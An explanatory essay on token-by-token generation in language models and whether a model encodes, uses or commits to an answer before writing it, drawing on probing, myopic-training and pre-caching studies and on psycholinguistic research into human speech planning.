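# Token-by-token generation and whether a language model represents its answer before writing it

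## How a model writes one token at a time, and what having an answer would mean

A large language model is a program that continues text. It writes a reply one piece at a time, each a word or part of a word, and repeats the same calculation over all the text so far to produce each piece. When someone asks a model for the capital of France and the reply opens with "The", does anything inside the model already represent "Paris", or does "Paris" first come up five words later? People who answer the same question usually feel that they knew the answer before they began the sentence. Psychologists have tested that impression, and computer scientists have looked for something comparable in models by reading their internal states, altering those states, and asking models to keep secrets. How to interpret the results depends on how a model produces text and on what counts as "having an answer".

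### The generation loop

The network inside a language model works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and looks up a number for each. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) uses the toy string abcababc to show how a vocabulary of tokens is built. The most common pair of neighbouring symbols is ab, and replacing it with a new symbol, d, gives dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. Run on a large body of English, the same procedure produces a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, which gives most common words a single token and leaves rarer words in several pieces. An answer such as a long surname may therefore take several tokens to write.

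A model's context is all the tokens it receives at a given step. One run of the network over the context, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software converts these scores into probabilities, picks one token according to a rule, and appends it to the context. Then the network runs again on the longer context. This process, called autoregressive generation, stops when the software picks a special token that marks the end of the text, or when the text reaches a maximum length.

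The formula is the softmax. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is the temperature, a number that the user or developer sets. Take an invented step in which the context is "The capital of France is" and, to keep the arithmetic short, the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token | Score | Probability at τ = 0.5 | at τ = 1 | at τ = 2 |
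|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5 | 0.997 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Lyon | 2 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| a | 1 | below 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

All three columns use the same scores. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly across the tokens. (The middle column adds up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding.)

There remains the choice of a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "Paris", at any temperature. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that at temperature 1 about six draws in a hundred give something other than "Paris", and at temperature 2 about one in four. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Many systems use a compromise, which Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, describe: they keep only the tokens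 that together make up most of the probability, and sample among those. (The same authors take the loop as a reason to deny that a model understands the questions it answers.)

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive steps gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x_1, …, x_n) = Π_t p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) takes this rule from ordinary probability theory, where it holds for any sequence. So although the network only outputs probabilities for the next token, it implicitly assigns a probability to every possible reply.

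Greedy decoding may not find the most probable of those replies. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.3, while another opening token has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. The first reply has probability 0.18 and the second 0.36, but greedy decoding chooses the first opening token and, as Baptista and colleagues stress, never goes back to change it. Beam search, which takes more computation, compares sequences of several tokens before choosing one. In that case, the software around the network does any looking ahead. Whether the network itself looks ahead during a forward pass is a separate question.

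Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes each step as a causal chain in which the tokens so far determine the model's state, the state determines the scores, a rule selects a token based on the scores, and that token is added to the history. Chance enters only at the selection. Two runs with the same tokens so far are therefore in the same state, even if one then produces "Paris" and the other "Lyon".

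### Where an answer could sit inside the model

Developers train a network by adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, until it predicts the next token well on a very large body of text. The weights stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular context during a forward pass, so they differ between contexts. A well-trained model has the link between France and Paris somewhere in its weights even when it isn't running, which is closer to what we would call knowledge in a person. An answer to a question someone has just asked would have to appear in the activations.

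Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) calls the standard architecture. A transformer turns each token in the context into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector at each position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, which is why *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, likens it to a shared memory. At the bottom of the stack, each vector holds little beyond the identity of its own token. The layers then do whatever computation leads from "is" to "Paris". At the top, multiplying the vector at the last position by a fixed matrix gives the scores for the next token.

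Each layer has two parts. One is a small neural network that transforms the vector at each position separately. The other, attention, moves information between positions. From the vector at position k the model computes a query q_k, and from the vector at every position l a key k_l and a value v_l, all three by multiplication with matrices from the weights. The weight that position k gives to position l is

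exp(q_k · k_l) / Σ_j exp(q_k · k_j)

which is a softmax again, this time over positions. The layer then adds the weighted sum of the values, after a further transformation, to the residual stream at k. In "The capital of France is", the position of "is" can in this way take up something from "capital" and something from "France". A position can draw only on itself and on earlier positions, never on later ones.

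The vector above a token may therefore contain information about much more than that token. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026), a study of models that drop old tokens from memory, points out that traces of a dropped token can survive in the vectors of the tokens that came after it. In the same way, the vector above "France" could contain something about Paris, because by then the model has already processed "capital of".

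Attention needs the keys and values of all earlier positions at every step, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how companies manage this cache, divides the model's work into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and caches one key and one value per token in each layer. During decoding, it adds one token at a time, and each new token's query attends to everything in the cache. The model has therefore processed the entire question before it writes a word of the reply, and the results remain available at every later step.

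*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) describes the cache as the model's memory state, carried from one step to the next. A model might store an answer there, but that answer would also be determined by the tokens so far. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) proves as a lemma that, for a fixed model whose forward pass involves no randomness, those tokens determine the cache completely. If the cache is deleted, running the model again over the same tokens recreates it. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) similarly argues that keys and values are functions of the residual stream, so the cache holds nothing that the residual stream did not.

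The lemma allows the cache to encode "Paris" before the model writes "Paris". The question doesn't contain the word, but the question and the weights together may well produce it. The lemma rules out a choice that differs between two runs with the same tokens. A model can therefore pick a number at random and retain it only if the random outcome affects which token is written, because no other channel carries that outcome forward.

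### Encoded, used and committed answers

Suppose a user asks "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies "The capital of France is Paris." Once the context ends in "is", the top layer gives "Paris" a high score because the model chooses the next token from these scores, so finding "Paris" there doesn't show that the model represented the answer earlier. At an earlier point, for example after the question mark and before "The", one can ask whether the activations encode the answer, whether the model uses that encoding, and whether it has committed to one answer. People who argue about whether a model "knows what it is going to say" are often asking different questions from this list.

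An *encoded* answer is one that an observer can recover from the activations before the model writes it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations. If the answers to a large set of questions are Paris, Rome, Madrid and Lisbon in equal numbers, someone who can't see the activations has a one-in-four chance of guessing the coming answer, which is an uncertainty of two bits. If a probe predicts the answer correctly every time on questions it wasn't trained on, the uncertainty falls to zero, so the activations carry two bits of information about the answer. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where X is the answer, Y is the activations, H(X) is the uncertainty about the answer, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that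 such information belongs to a pattern of activations across many inputs, so it makes no sense to ask whether a single vector carries it on its own.

Encoding is a weak test of whether a model has an answer. In the example just given, the probe might read off the name of the country and supply the capital itself. Even when the model does encode the answer, it may not use it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the examples of a model that repeats a single token forever and another that counts up by twos. A probe could predict either model's tokens far in advance, though neither task requires preparation.

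A *used* answer is an encoded answer that affects what the model writes. To show that an answer is used, researchers have to change the encoding and see the text change. Hanna and Ameisen give the example "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may have a representation of Austin at the position of "Texas", and if erasing it stops the model from writing "Austin" later, the model was using it. Researchers can also steer the model, which means adding a vector to the activations that favours a chosen concept. It is difficult to change only one property, because the same vector may encode the city, the country and the grammar of the sentence. An edit that damages all three will change the output without showing much about the city. Harding therefore asks for an intervention that reduces the information about one property and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

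Some researchers set a stricter standard for planning. Hanna and Ameisen count something as latent planning only if an internal representation causes the model to write a certain later word and also to write a context that suits that word. The Austin example probably doesn't meet the second condition, since anyone can predict the "is" after "Texas" without knowing the capital. A better test is "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" if "accountant" is to follow, but "a" for most other nouns. If the model's representation of "accountant" influenced its choice of article, a later word would be affecting an earlier one.

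Other papers make a similar distinction between encoding and use, in different terms. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) requires both a "future-token encoding" and a "precursor influence" for planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes representations that are merely compatible with planning, which a probe can find, from causally active ones, which require an intervention to establish.

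A *committed* answer is one answer fixed in advance, so that repeated continuations from the same point would agree on it. Use does not guarantee this, as the invented scores show. Suppose an edit to the activations lowers the score of "Paris" from 5 to 2. At temperature 1 its probability drops from 0.94 to 0.42, so whatever the edit removed was plainly in use. Yet before the edit some continuations already went to "Lyon". The model leaned heavily towards one answer and had another in reserve. (One should count answers here and not tokens. A reply that continues with "a" may still end up as "a city called Paris".)

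Shkolnikov gives a case where the only issue is whether the model committed to an answer. A user tells a model to choose a number between 1 and 10 secretly and to reply only "DONE". Some turns later the user asks for the number, and the model writes "7". To test whether it had chosen 7 at the start, one can rerun the game with greedy decoding up to the final question and use sampling only for the final reply. Every run then reaches that question in an identical state. If one run replies 7 and another replies 3, no run had its own number beforehand, and the difference arose when the last token was sampled.

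Disagreement among continuations rules out a commitment, but agreement is harder to interpret. With greedy decoding, the continuations always agree, because a fixed rule applied to the same scores returns the same token. With sampling, agreement does show a strong preference, but the preference may arise only when the question is asked. A model that habitually writes "7" whenever a user asks for a number would pass every time, even with nothing about 7 in its activations at the moment of "DONE". Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of taking the later report as proof of the earlier choice. Excluding it would require finding the 7 in the earlier activations, which leads back to the questions of encoding and use.

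### What philosophers ask of a representation

Machine learning researchers often use "representation" for any activation between input and output. In that sense, a model trivially represents its answer, along with everything else it computes. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for an internal state that stands in for something and so helps explain the system's behaviour. Harding collects three widely accepted criteria: the state carries information about the thing, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the thing.

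The first two correspond closely to encoding and use. In the stock example, smoke carries information about fire but represents nothing to a forest. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the streets and also about the ink available at the factory where it was printed. Its owner uses the information about the streets to find the way and doesn't use the information about the ink, so the map represents only the streets. If the owner could only use it to mop up spilled milk, it would not serve as a map. Yetman adds that the behaviour a representation supports should be robust, meaning it survives small changes in the circumstances.

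Harding and Yetman disagree about whether a representation must be capable of being wrong. Harding requires it because representations should explain failures as well as successes. If a model rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" because it has taken "waltzes" for a verb, we should be able to say that its internal state is mistaken. Yetman drops the requirement because accuracy alone explains neither success nor failure. A person who holds a map of Toronto upside down reliably gets lost even though the map is accurate, and a driver who keeps to the highways does fine with a map that is wrong about everything else. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises a related problem. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's strict notion of information, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so, which means a representation can't be wrong unless it is something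 more than information. Many philosophers look for this additional element in the state's history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adopts Nicholas Shea's view that learning from feedback can give a state its content if the state comes to play a reliable part in successful behaviour.

Harding's criterion is worth keeping for this question, whatever its general merits. A model that is about to write "Lyon" may encode and use "Lyon", in which case it has an answer in advance, though a wrong one. A probe for only the correct capital would miss it. Neither philosopher lists commitment as a criterion. A state can represent Paris even if the model might still write something else, much as a person can have a name in mind and hesitate to say it.

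### Which evidence bears on which question

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), drawing on Harding, pairs each criterion with an experiment. A successful probe is evidence that the model's state contains the information. If removing the information makes the model do worse at its task, that is evidence that the model uses it. If correcting the information makes the model do better, that is evidence that the state was wrong. None of the three experiments tests commitment, which requires generating repeated continuations from the same point.

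Asking the model is the most natural method and the hardest to interpret, because the question adds tokens to the context and the reply comes from the new state they produce. A model may also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. This reasoning becomes part of the context and can state an answer in plain words for all later steps to use. An answer already in the text needs no hidden encoding, but this does not settle whether the model had the answer before the reasoning began.

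| Kind of evidence | What it can bear on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments from the architecture | Where an answer could be held, and what no model of this kind can store | Whether a given model holds one there |
| Probes | Encoded | Whether the model uses what the probe finds |
| Translations of activations into words | Encoded | Whether the translation is faithful, and whether the content has any effect |
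| Steering, erasing or replacing activations | Used | Whether the model would settle on the same answer every time |
| Games with a secret, replayed from one point | Committed | If the replies agree, whether the choice came before the question |
| Chains of thought and self-reports | All three, indirectly | Whether the words describe an earlier state or come from the present one |
| Studies of human speakers | What "having an answer first" amounts to in people | Whether a similar result in a model has a similar cause |

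## Arguments from the architecture and the training objective

Some writers take the generation loop as proof that a model has no answer in advance. Shardlow and Przybyła use the question "In which city is the oldest train station in the world?", to which a model may reply "Manchester". They grant that the reply happens to be true, but argue that the model has performed no operation that would show an understanding of the question. "Oldest", "train station" and "Manchester" often occurred together in its training text, which makes "Manchester" a likely next token. They add that the software runs the model from the same state for every new word, and that only the text written so far differs. Each run, they say, communicates with the next only by producing a single word.

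They wanted to refute the suggestion that LaMDA, a chatbot model from Google, was sentient. The remark about single words is part of their argument that separate runs are too loosely connected to form one conscious system. But it also poses a difficulty for the idea that a model represents its answer before writing it. If each run starts afresh and receives only one word from the run before, a model would have nowhere to keep "Paris" while it writes "The capital of France is".

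Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues instead from what it means to ask a model something. Someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public English text. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to that question. Shanahan then imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda. When Bob says "Burundi", he knows that a person is asking, has some idea of what she wants to know, and means to tell her a fact. A simple question-answering program built on a language model gives the same reply because hidden text before the question sets up a dialogue with a knowledgeable assistant, and "Burundi" is a likely continuation. Shanahan argues that knowing a word is likely to come next is different from knowing a fact. His example is the nursery rhyme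 "Twinkle, twinkle", where "little" is likely to come next but there is no fact to know.

Shanahan's argument is about when the word "know" is appropriate. He allows that a model encodes knowledge in the sense that an encyclopedia does. Even if a probe recovered "Burundi" from the activations at the question mark, the program would still lack Bob's intention to inform Alice and his means of checking. But the argument gives no reason to think such a probe would fail. To predict which words are likely to follow a question, a network may have to work out the answer. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) rejects the reading that a model is *just* a next-token predictor. He would now write that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, instead of "reduced to" it as in the earlier paper.

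### What one run takes over from earlier ones

The claim about the "same state" is true of the weights but not of the activations. The keys and values computed at the question mark in "What is the capital of France?" remain available at every later step. Suppose layer 20 has computed a representation of Paris at that position. Several tokens later, when the model processes "is", attention in layer 21 can copy that representation from the question mark's position, so the model does not need to look up the capital again.

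This does not depend on the cache either, because the network itself provides the path from the question mark to "is". The cache only saves time. Without it, every run would recompute the activations at the question mark, and later positions would use them as before.

One run of the model therefore passes on much more than a word. The small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. For each token, it caches 12 × 768 numbers as keys and the same number as values, for a total of 18,432 numbers that every later step can use. Its vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the choice of one token carries at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6, bits of information.

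In one sense, though, each step adds only a single word of new information. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, consider where a chat assistant could keep a secret number. The weights can't hold it because they are the same for all users, and the visible transcript would reveal it. The cache can't hold it either, because the tokens and the weights determine everything in it. They conclude that a number the model "decides" on without writing it down leaves no trace in the hardware. Hidden reasoning can hold the number if the system keeps that reasoning from one turn to the next, but then the model has written the number in tokens the user can't see.

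Both statements are true because a computation can produce a useful result without adding information. If a person works out 17 × 24 and writes 408 on a slip of paper, the slip contains nothing that the question and the rules of arithmetic did not already determine. It is still useful, because reading 408 is much quicker than multiplying again. In the notation of the previous section, H(cache | tokens, weights) = 0, which means that someone who knew the tokens and the weights, and had unlimited time, would learn nothing from the cache. The cache is still useful to a later layer, because that layer can do very little computation of its own.

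The determinism of the cache therefore counts only against an unwritten random choice, such as a secret number, and not against an early "Paris". (Kocakir and Ugurdag build their case on an impossibility theorem about agents with secrets and on an earlier argument from the game of 20 Questions.)

### How much a fixed number of layers can compute

Another argument is based on the time a model spends on each token. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) argues that a system that takes constant time to produce the next token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. The example is a yes/no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. This problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a procedure can confirm every "yes" but may run forever when the answer is "no". A model asked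 for one word spends no longer on a hard case than on an easy one. A more recent version of the argument, in *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues), is that the model produces every token in a single forward pass, however difficult the token is, and must commit to it without exploring alternatives.

"Constant" refers here to the number of layers, since attention does more work when the context is longer. The vector at position i after layer k is a function of the vectors at positions 1 to i after layer k − 1, so information can move to later positions and higher layers, but never back to lower layers. No later position can read a result that first appears in the top layer at the question mark. Before the model writes anything, then, a chain of dependent steps can be no longer than the stack of layers allows. Writing a token lifts this restriction, because the token carries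 information from the top layer into the bottom layer of the next run.

The argument is therefore sound for questions that need more successive steps than the layers can carry out. The model can't have the answer to such a question when it finishes reading it, except by a lucky guess or from memory. Retrieving the capital of France is far below this limit. Written reasoning moves the limit, and Kambhampati and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such reasoning changes the task. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examines how far the limit moves, asking how simple a next-token predictor can be and still simulate general computation by running repeatedly on its own output.

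Kambhampati and colleagues also reported that, on average, only about 12% of the plans written by GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, could be executed and reached the goal. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus (2024) solved 59.3% of a set of block-stacking problems without an example to follow, but none when misleading names disguised the same problems. These models are old, and the tests measure only whether a written plan is correct. A model may well represent a bad plan before writing it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reply that constant time still leaves room for simpler, heuristic planning. People also plan their sentences with limited planning abilities. Maar and colleagues support this with interventions at the question mark that change both the article and the noun of the reply.

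### The article before the noun

It may still seem that a program which only ever computes the next token has no use for later ones. An invented case shows why this doesn't follow. Someone asks a model which animal it would most like to see, and the model's probabilities for the whole reply are

- "an elephant": 0.40
- "a whale": 0.35
- "a hippo": 0.25

The next token is an article. The probability of each article is the total probability of the replies that begin with it, which is 0.40 for "an" and 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 for "a". After "a", "whale" has probability 0.35 / 0.60 = 0.58 and "hippo" has 0.42. After "an", "elephant" is certain. Multiplying the article's probability by the noun's gives the original probability of each of the three replies.

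Any probability distribution over complete texts can be expressed as a set of next-token distributions. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this by summing out the last token, then the one before it, and so on, and dividing the probability of each sequence by that of the sequence one token shorter. The correspondence is one-to-one, so the two forms describe the same thing. Even if a writer planned every sentence to the last word before starting, the resulting texts would have a token-by-token description, so such a description does not show that there was no plan.

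Blondel and colleagues also derive what the next-token scores have to contain. Let r(s, y) be the immediate score for adding token y to the text s, and q(s, y) the score that an ideal next-token predictor gives it. Unless y ends the text,

q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y), where V(s, y) = log Σ exp q(s + y, y′)

and the sum runs over every token y′ that could come after y. The term V is the value of everything the text could still become. In the animal example, one can assign the whole score to the noun and none to the article. Then q for "a" is log(0.35 + 0.25) = −0.51 and q for "an" is log 0.40 = −0.92, and the softmax of these two scores is 0.60 and 0.40. The scores of the articles consist entirely of information about the nouns.

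Computing V exactly is infeasible for real texts because GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an autoregressive model as a sampler that replaces these intractable sums with learned approximations. The mathematics defines the right scores but not how a network approximates them. The network might represent elephants and whales, or it might rely on some cruder regularity.

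Ignoring the noun altogether would increase the model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 85% of the articles across all questions of this kind are "a", and one model always predicts this average. On the animal question, its expected loss for the article is −(0.40 ln 0.15 + 0.60 ln 0.85) = 0.86. A model that predicts 0.40 for "an" and 0.60 for "a" has an expected loss of 0.67. Training penalises loss, so it will favour the second model, which needs some information about the noun in its activations before it writes the article.

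To choose between "a" and "an", the model needs only the total probability of nouns that begin with a vowel sound, without any record of which nouns they are. It doesn't need to have committed to a noun. With sampling, "elephant" is still possible when the model reaches the article, and is ruled out only if the model draws "a". Greedy decoding picks "a" (0.60) and then "whale" (0.58), although "elephant" was the most likely single answer. Someone who correctly read from the activations at the question mark that the model favoured "elephant" would then see it write "whale".

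### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

The choice between "a" and "an" is a special case because it depends on the word that follows. Usually a model can predict the next word without working out a later one. After "What is the capital of France?", for example, it can predict "The" without having retrieved "Paris". Would training ever encourage it to retrieve "Paris" at that point?

Training could teach a model to prepare for later tokens, because the loss covers every position in a training text. Training uses the gradient of the total loss to adjust each weight in the direction that reduces that loss. The computation at position i affects the prediction there and, through attention, the predictions at all later positions. If ℓ_j is the loss at position j and θ_i is the weights as used at position i, the gradient is the sum of ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i over all pairs with i ≤ j. The terms with i < j push the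 weights towards computing things at position i that improve later predictions. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post, makes the same observation about optimising accuracy over a whole sequence. A commenter on the post adds that a network of limited capacity may do best by giving up a little accuracy on the present token for a larger gain on later ones.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why the activations at one position might contain information useful at later positions. In *pre-caching*, the model computes features that are irrelevant to the next token because they will help later. In the *breadcrumbs* case, the features that best predict the next token also help later, so the model does no extra computation for later tokens. Information about "elephant" at the position before "an" would be a breadcrumb,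 while "Paris", computed at the question mark when the next token is "The", would be pre-cached.

Either kind of information can encode an answer, and later positions may use it. The two kinds differ in why training put the information there and in whether having it makes the model worse at predicting the immediate next token. So evidence for breadcrumbs is not evidence that the model lacks an answer.

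### Training without a reward for the future

To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues devised *myopic training*. The forward pass is unchanged, so each position can still read the activations of earlier ones. The weight update, however, treats those earlier activations as constants, so the loss at each position sends no gradient back to the computation at earlier positions. A myopic model can still use breadcrumbs, but training never rewards it for preparing information for later positions. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, the *myopia gap*, measures how much pre-caching helps on a given kind of data.

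They first built a task that calls for computing values before they are needed. At each position n, the model receives a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. When the switch is 0, the correct output is x_n. When it is 1, the correct output is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding inputs. A two-layer transformer can do this easily if its first layer computes sin(10x_n) at every position and its second layer adds up ten stored results. The model doesn't need sin(10x_n) for the output at position n. But if it hasn't computed the sines in advance, it has to compute all ten from the raw numbers in one layer.

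| p | Chance that none of the next ten outputs needs a given sine | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing. The ordinary models did well even at p = 0.01, where nine in ten sines are never needed. Probes found sin(10x_n) in their activations after the first layer and the sines from earlier positions only after the second, which fits a method of computing each sine in advance and adding them later. Because x_n and sin(10x_n) are almost uncorrelated, a linear probe could not have computed the sine from x_n on its own. These results show that transformers can learn to pre-cache when it helps with the task.

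The results were different for ordinary English. Wu and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each. The last column of the table expresses the loss as the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty.

| Training | Loss | Equivalent number of options |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30 |
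| Myopic, but reading the activations of a finished ordinary model | 3.26 | 26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 | 206 |

Reading earlier positions reduces the loss by 2.05, and a myopic model gets 1.93 of that, or 94%, so GPT-2 can get most of the benefit of its context from breadcrumbs. The third row tests how much preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's next-token predictions. The model in that row uses all its capacity for the next token, since another model has already done any preparation. Its loss is only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model was apparently giving up very little to prepare for later tokens.

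These are averages over all tokens, though, and few positions in ordinary text are like the end of a question, where a definite answer is due several tokens later. A model might prepare thoroughly for later tokens at those positions and hardly anywhere else, and the mean loss would barely reflect it.

Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia, a family of models from 2023, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million upwards the gap in loss grew with size, and they judge pre-caching to be no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. They had to start from models that had already gone through ordinary training and train them myopically for a short period, so the gap may differ from that of a model trained myopically from the start. All these models are small by present standards. If the trend continues, the GPT-2 result understates pre-caching in current models, but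 the experiment doesn't establish by how much.

The gap also depends on the task. When the same GPT-2 architecture learned to multiply, the ordinary version got 99% of products of a four-digit and an eight-digit number exactly right, and the myopic version got 26%. Wu and colleagues also padded numbers of up to five digits with extra zeros, which are trivial to predict, so the model can use those positions for other computation. Padding to ten digits raised the ordinary model's accuracy on five-by-five-digit products to 99% but lowered the myopic model's from 39% to 5%. The ordinary model had evidently been using the idle positions to work on the product. A model that begins its reply with "The capital of France is" is in a similar position, because it writes easy tokens before the one that matters.

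### Other sources of look-ahead

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third route, which they call *circuit sharing*. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so weights trained to retrieve "Paris" at "is", where it is needed to predict the next token, may also retrieve it at the question mark. "Paris" would then appear early even though training never rewarded its early appearance. Rofin and colleagues show that the three routes together account for the whole gradient: the direct route through the next token, pre-caching through later tokens, and circuit sharing through other positions.

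One test of this used a transformer trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Some squares on the board don't affect which moves are legal next. The model represented those squares less well than the others, but probes could still recover their state. The direct route contributed nothing measurable to these representations, while pre-caching and sharing both did.

Rofin and colleagues found a far larger myopia gap on language than Wu and colleagues did. Small GPT-2-like models trained on simple children's stories reached a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, equivalent to choosing among about 13 and 27 equally likely options, respectively. Some circuits rely on pre-caching because they need two rounds of attention, such as the one that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. Each position must first record which token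 came before it, and this record often doesn't help predict that position's own next token. Because the record only describes the past, the gap should not be read as evidence of large-scale planning. Myopic training made little difference to how well the models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations. Part of the difference between the two studies' results may come from where they cut the gradient. Wu and colleagues let later positions train the weights that turn earlier activations into keys and values, while Rofin and colleagues blocked this as well.

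Rofin and colleagues' most direct evidence on later words comes from Gemma 2 2B, a 2024 Google model with about two billion parameters. They erased many features in its activations, each at one position, and compared the effect on all later predictions with the effect on the very next one. A high ratio suggests that the feature is there to help with later predictions. Separately, they trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one. These maps relied less on high-ratio features than on the others, whereas they should have relied on them most if pre-caching explained the model's look-ahead. Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs, and it is for running text, where nearby words tend to share a topic and a grammar. It is less informative about how a model retrieves an answer. Also, the features with the most extreme ratios mostly concerned code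 and other formal material, where something like working ahead would be most useful.

How far ahead a model prepares seems to depend on what it has learned to do. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compressed models' activations into short codes and measured how much information these codes carried about later tokens. In a task based on a formal grammar, the information fell off steadily beyond the next few tokens. In a path-finding task, where an early step is right only if it leads to the goal, the information stayed comparatively high.

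### What training on fixed text leaves out

Next-token training rewards a model for predicting later tokens, never for causing them. The model reads text that someone has already written, so its prediction at one position has no effect on what comes next. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls such training "consequence-blind". For example, a model learns to write "an" when "elephant" is likely to follow, but it gets no credit for choosing "a" so that a better answer, "whale", can follow.

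Supplying the correct earlier tokens in this way, known as teacher forcing, can also prevent a model from learning to look ahead, even if next-token training rewards looking ahead in principle. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) describes a minimal planning task that is straightforward to learn, but that two quite different architectures failed to learn under teacher forcing. Preliminary results suggested that training a model to predict several tokens in advance solved the problem.

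Developers of chat models usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole replies and receives a reward for each. Blondel and colleagues give the ideal outcome when the training also penalises departures from the original model: the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(R), where R is the reward. Suppose "an elephant" gets a reward of ln 3 and the replies naming the other two animals get 0. The weights become 1.20, 0.35 and 0.25, so the probabilities of "elephant" and "an" both rise from 0.40 to 0.67, although the article has no reward of its own. Greedy decoding now answers "an elephant". This stage therefore does reward a model for choosing a word that leads to a better reply. None of the myopic-training experiments included reinforcement learning.

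## Studies of people: what a speaker has in mind before answering

People who contrast themselves with language models usually assume that a person has the answer before finding words for it. Psychologists have tested this mostly by timing speakers. If a harder answer makes someone start later, they were working on it before they spoke. If it makes them slow down partway through the sentence, they were still doing some of that work while talking.

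### From message to speech

The Dutch psycholinguist Willem Levelt set out the standard account in his 1989 book *Speaking*. A speaker first forms a message, an idea not yet in words. The speaker then selects a lemma for each part of the message and arranges the lemmas into a sentence. A lemma is an entry in the mental dictionary that gives a word's meaning and grammar but not its sound. Next, the speaker retrieves the sounds of the words and, finally, articulates them with the lips, tongue and larynx. On this account, someone who answers "Paris" has thought of the city, selected the noun and retrieved its sounds before starting to speak.

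Slips of the tongue give some support to the idea that speakers first choose a word and then retrieve its sounds. *Grammatical Gender Is on the Tip of Italian Tongues* (Vigliocco, Antonini and Garrett, 1997) quotes a speaker who said "shoulders" instead of "elbows", which is close in meaning, and another who said "mushroom" instead of "mustache", which is close in sound. A mistake in choosing the word would produce the first slip, and a mistake in retrieving its sounds would produce the second. But "shoulders" could also come from confusing the ideas themselves, before the speaker chose any word.

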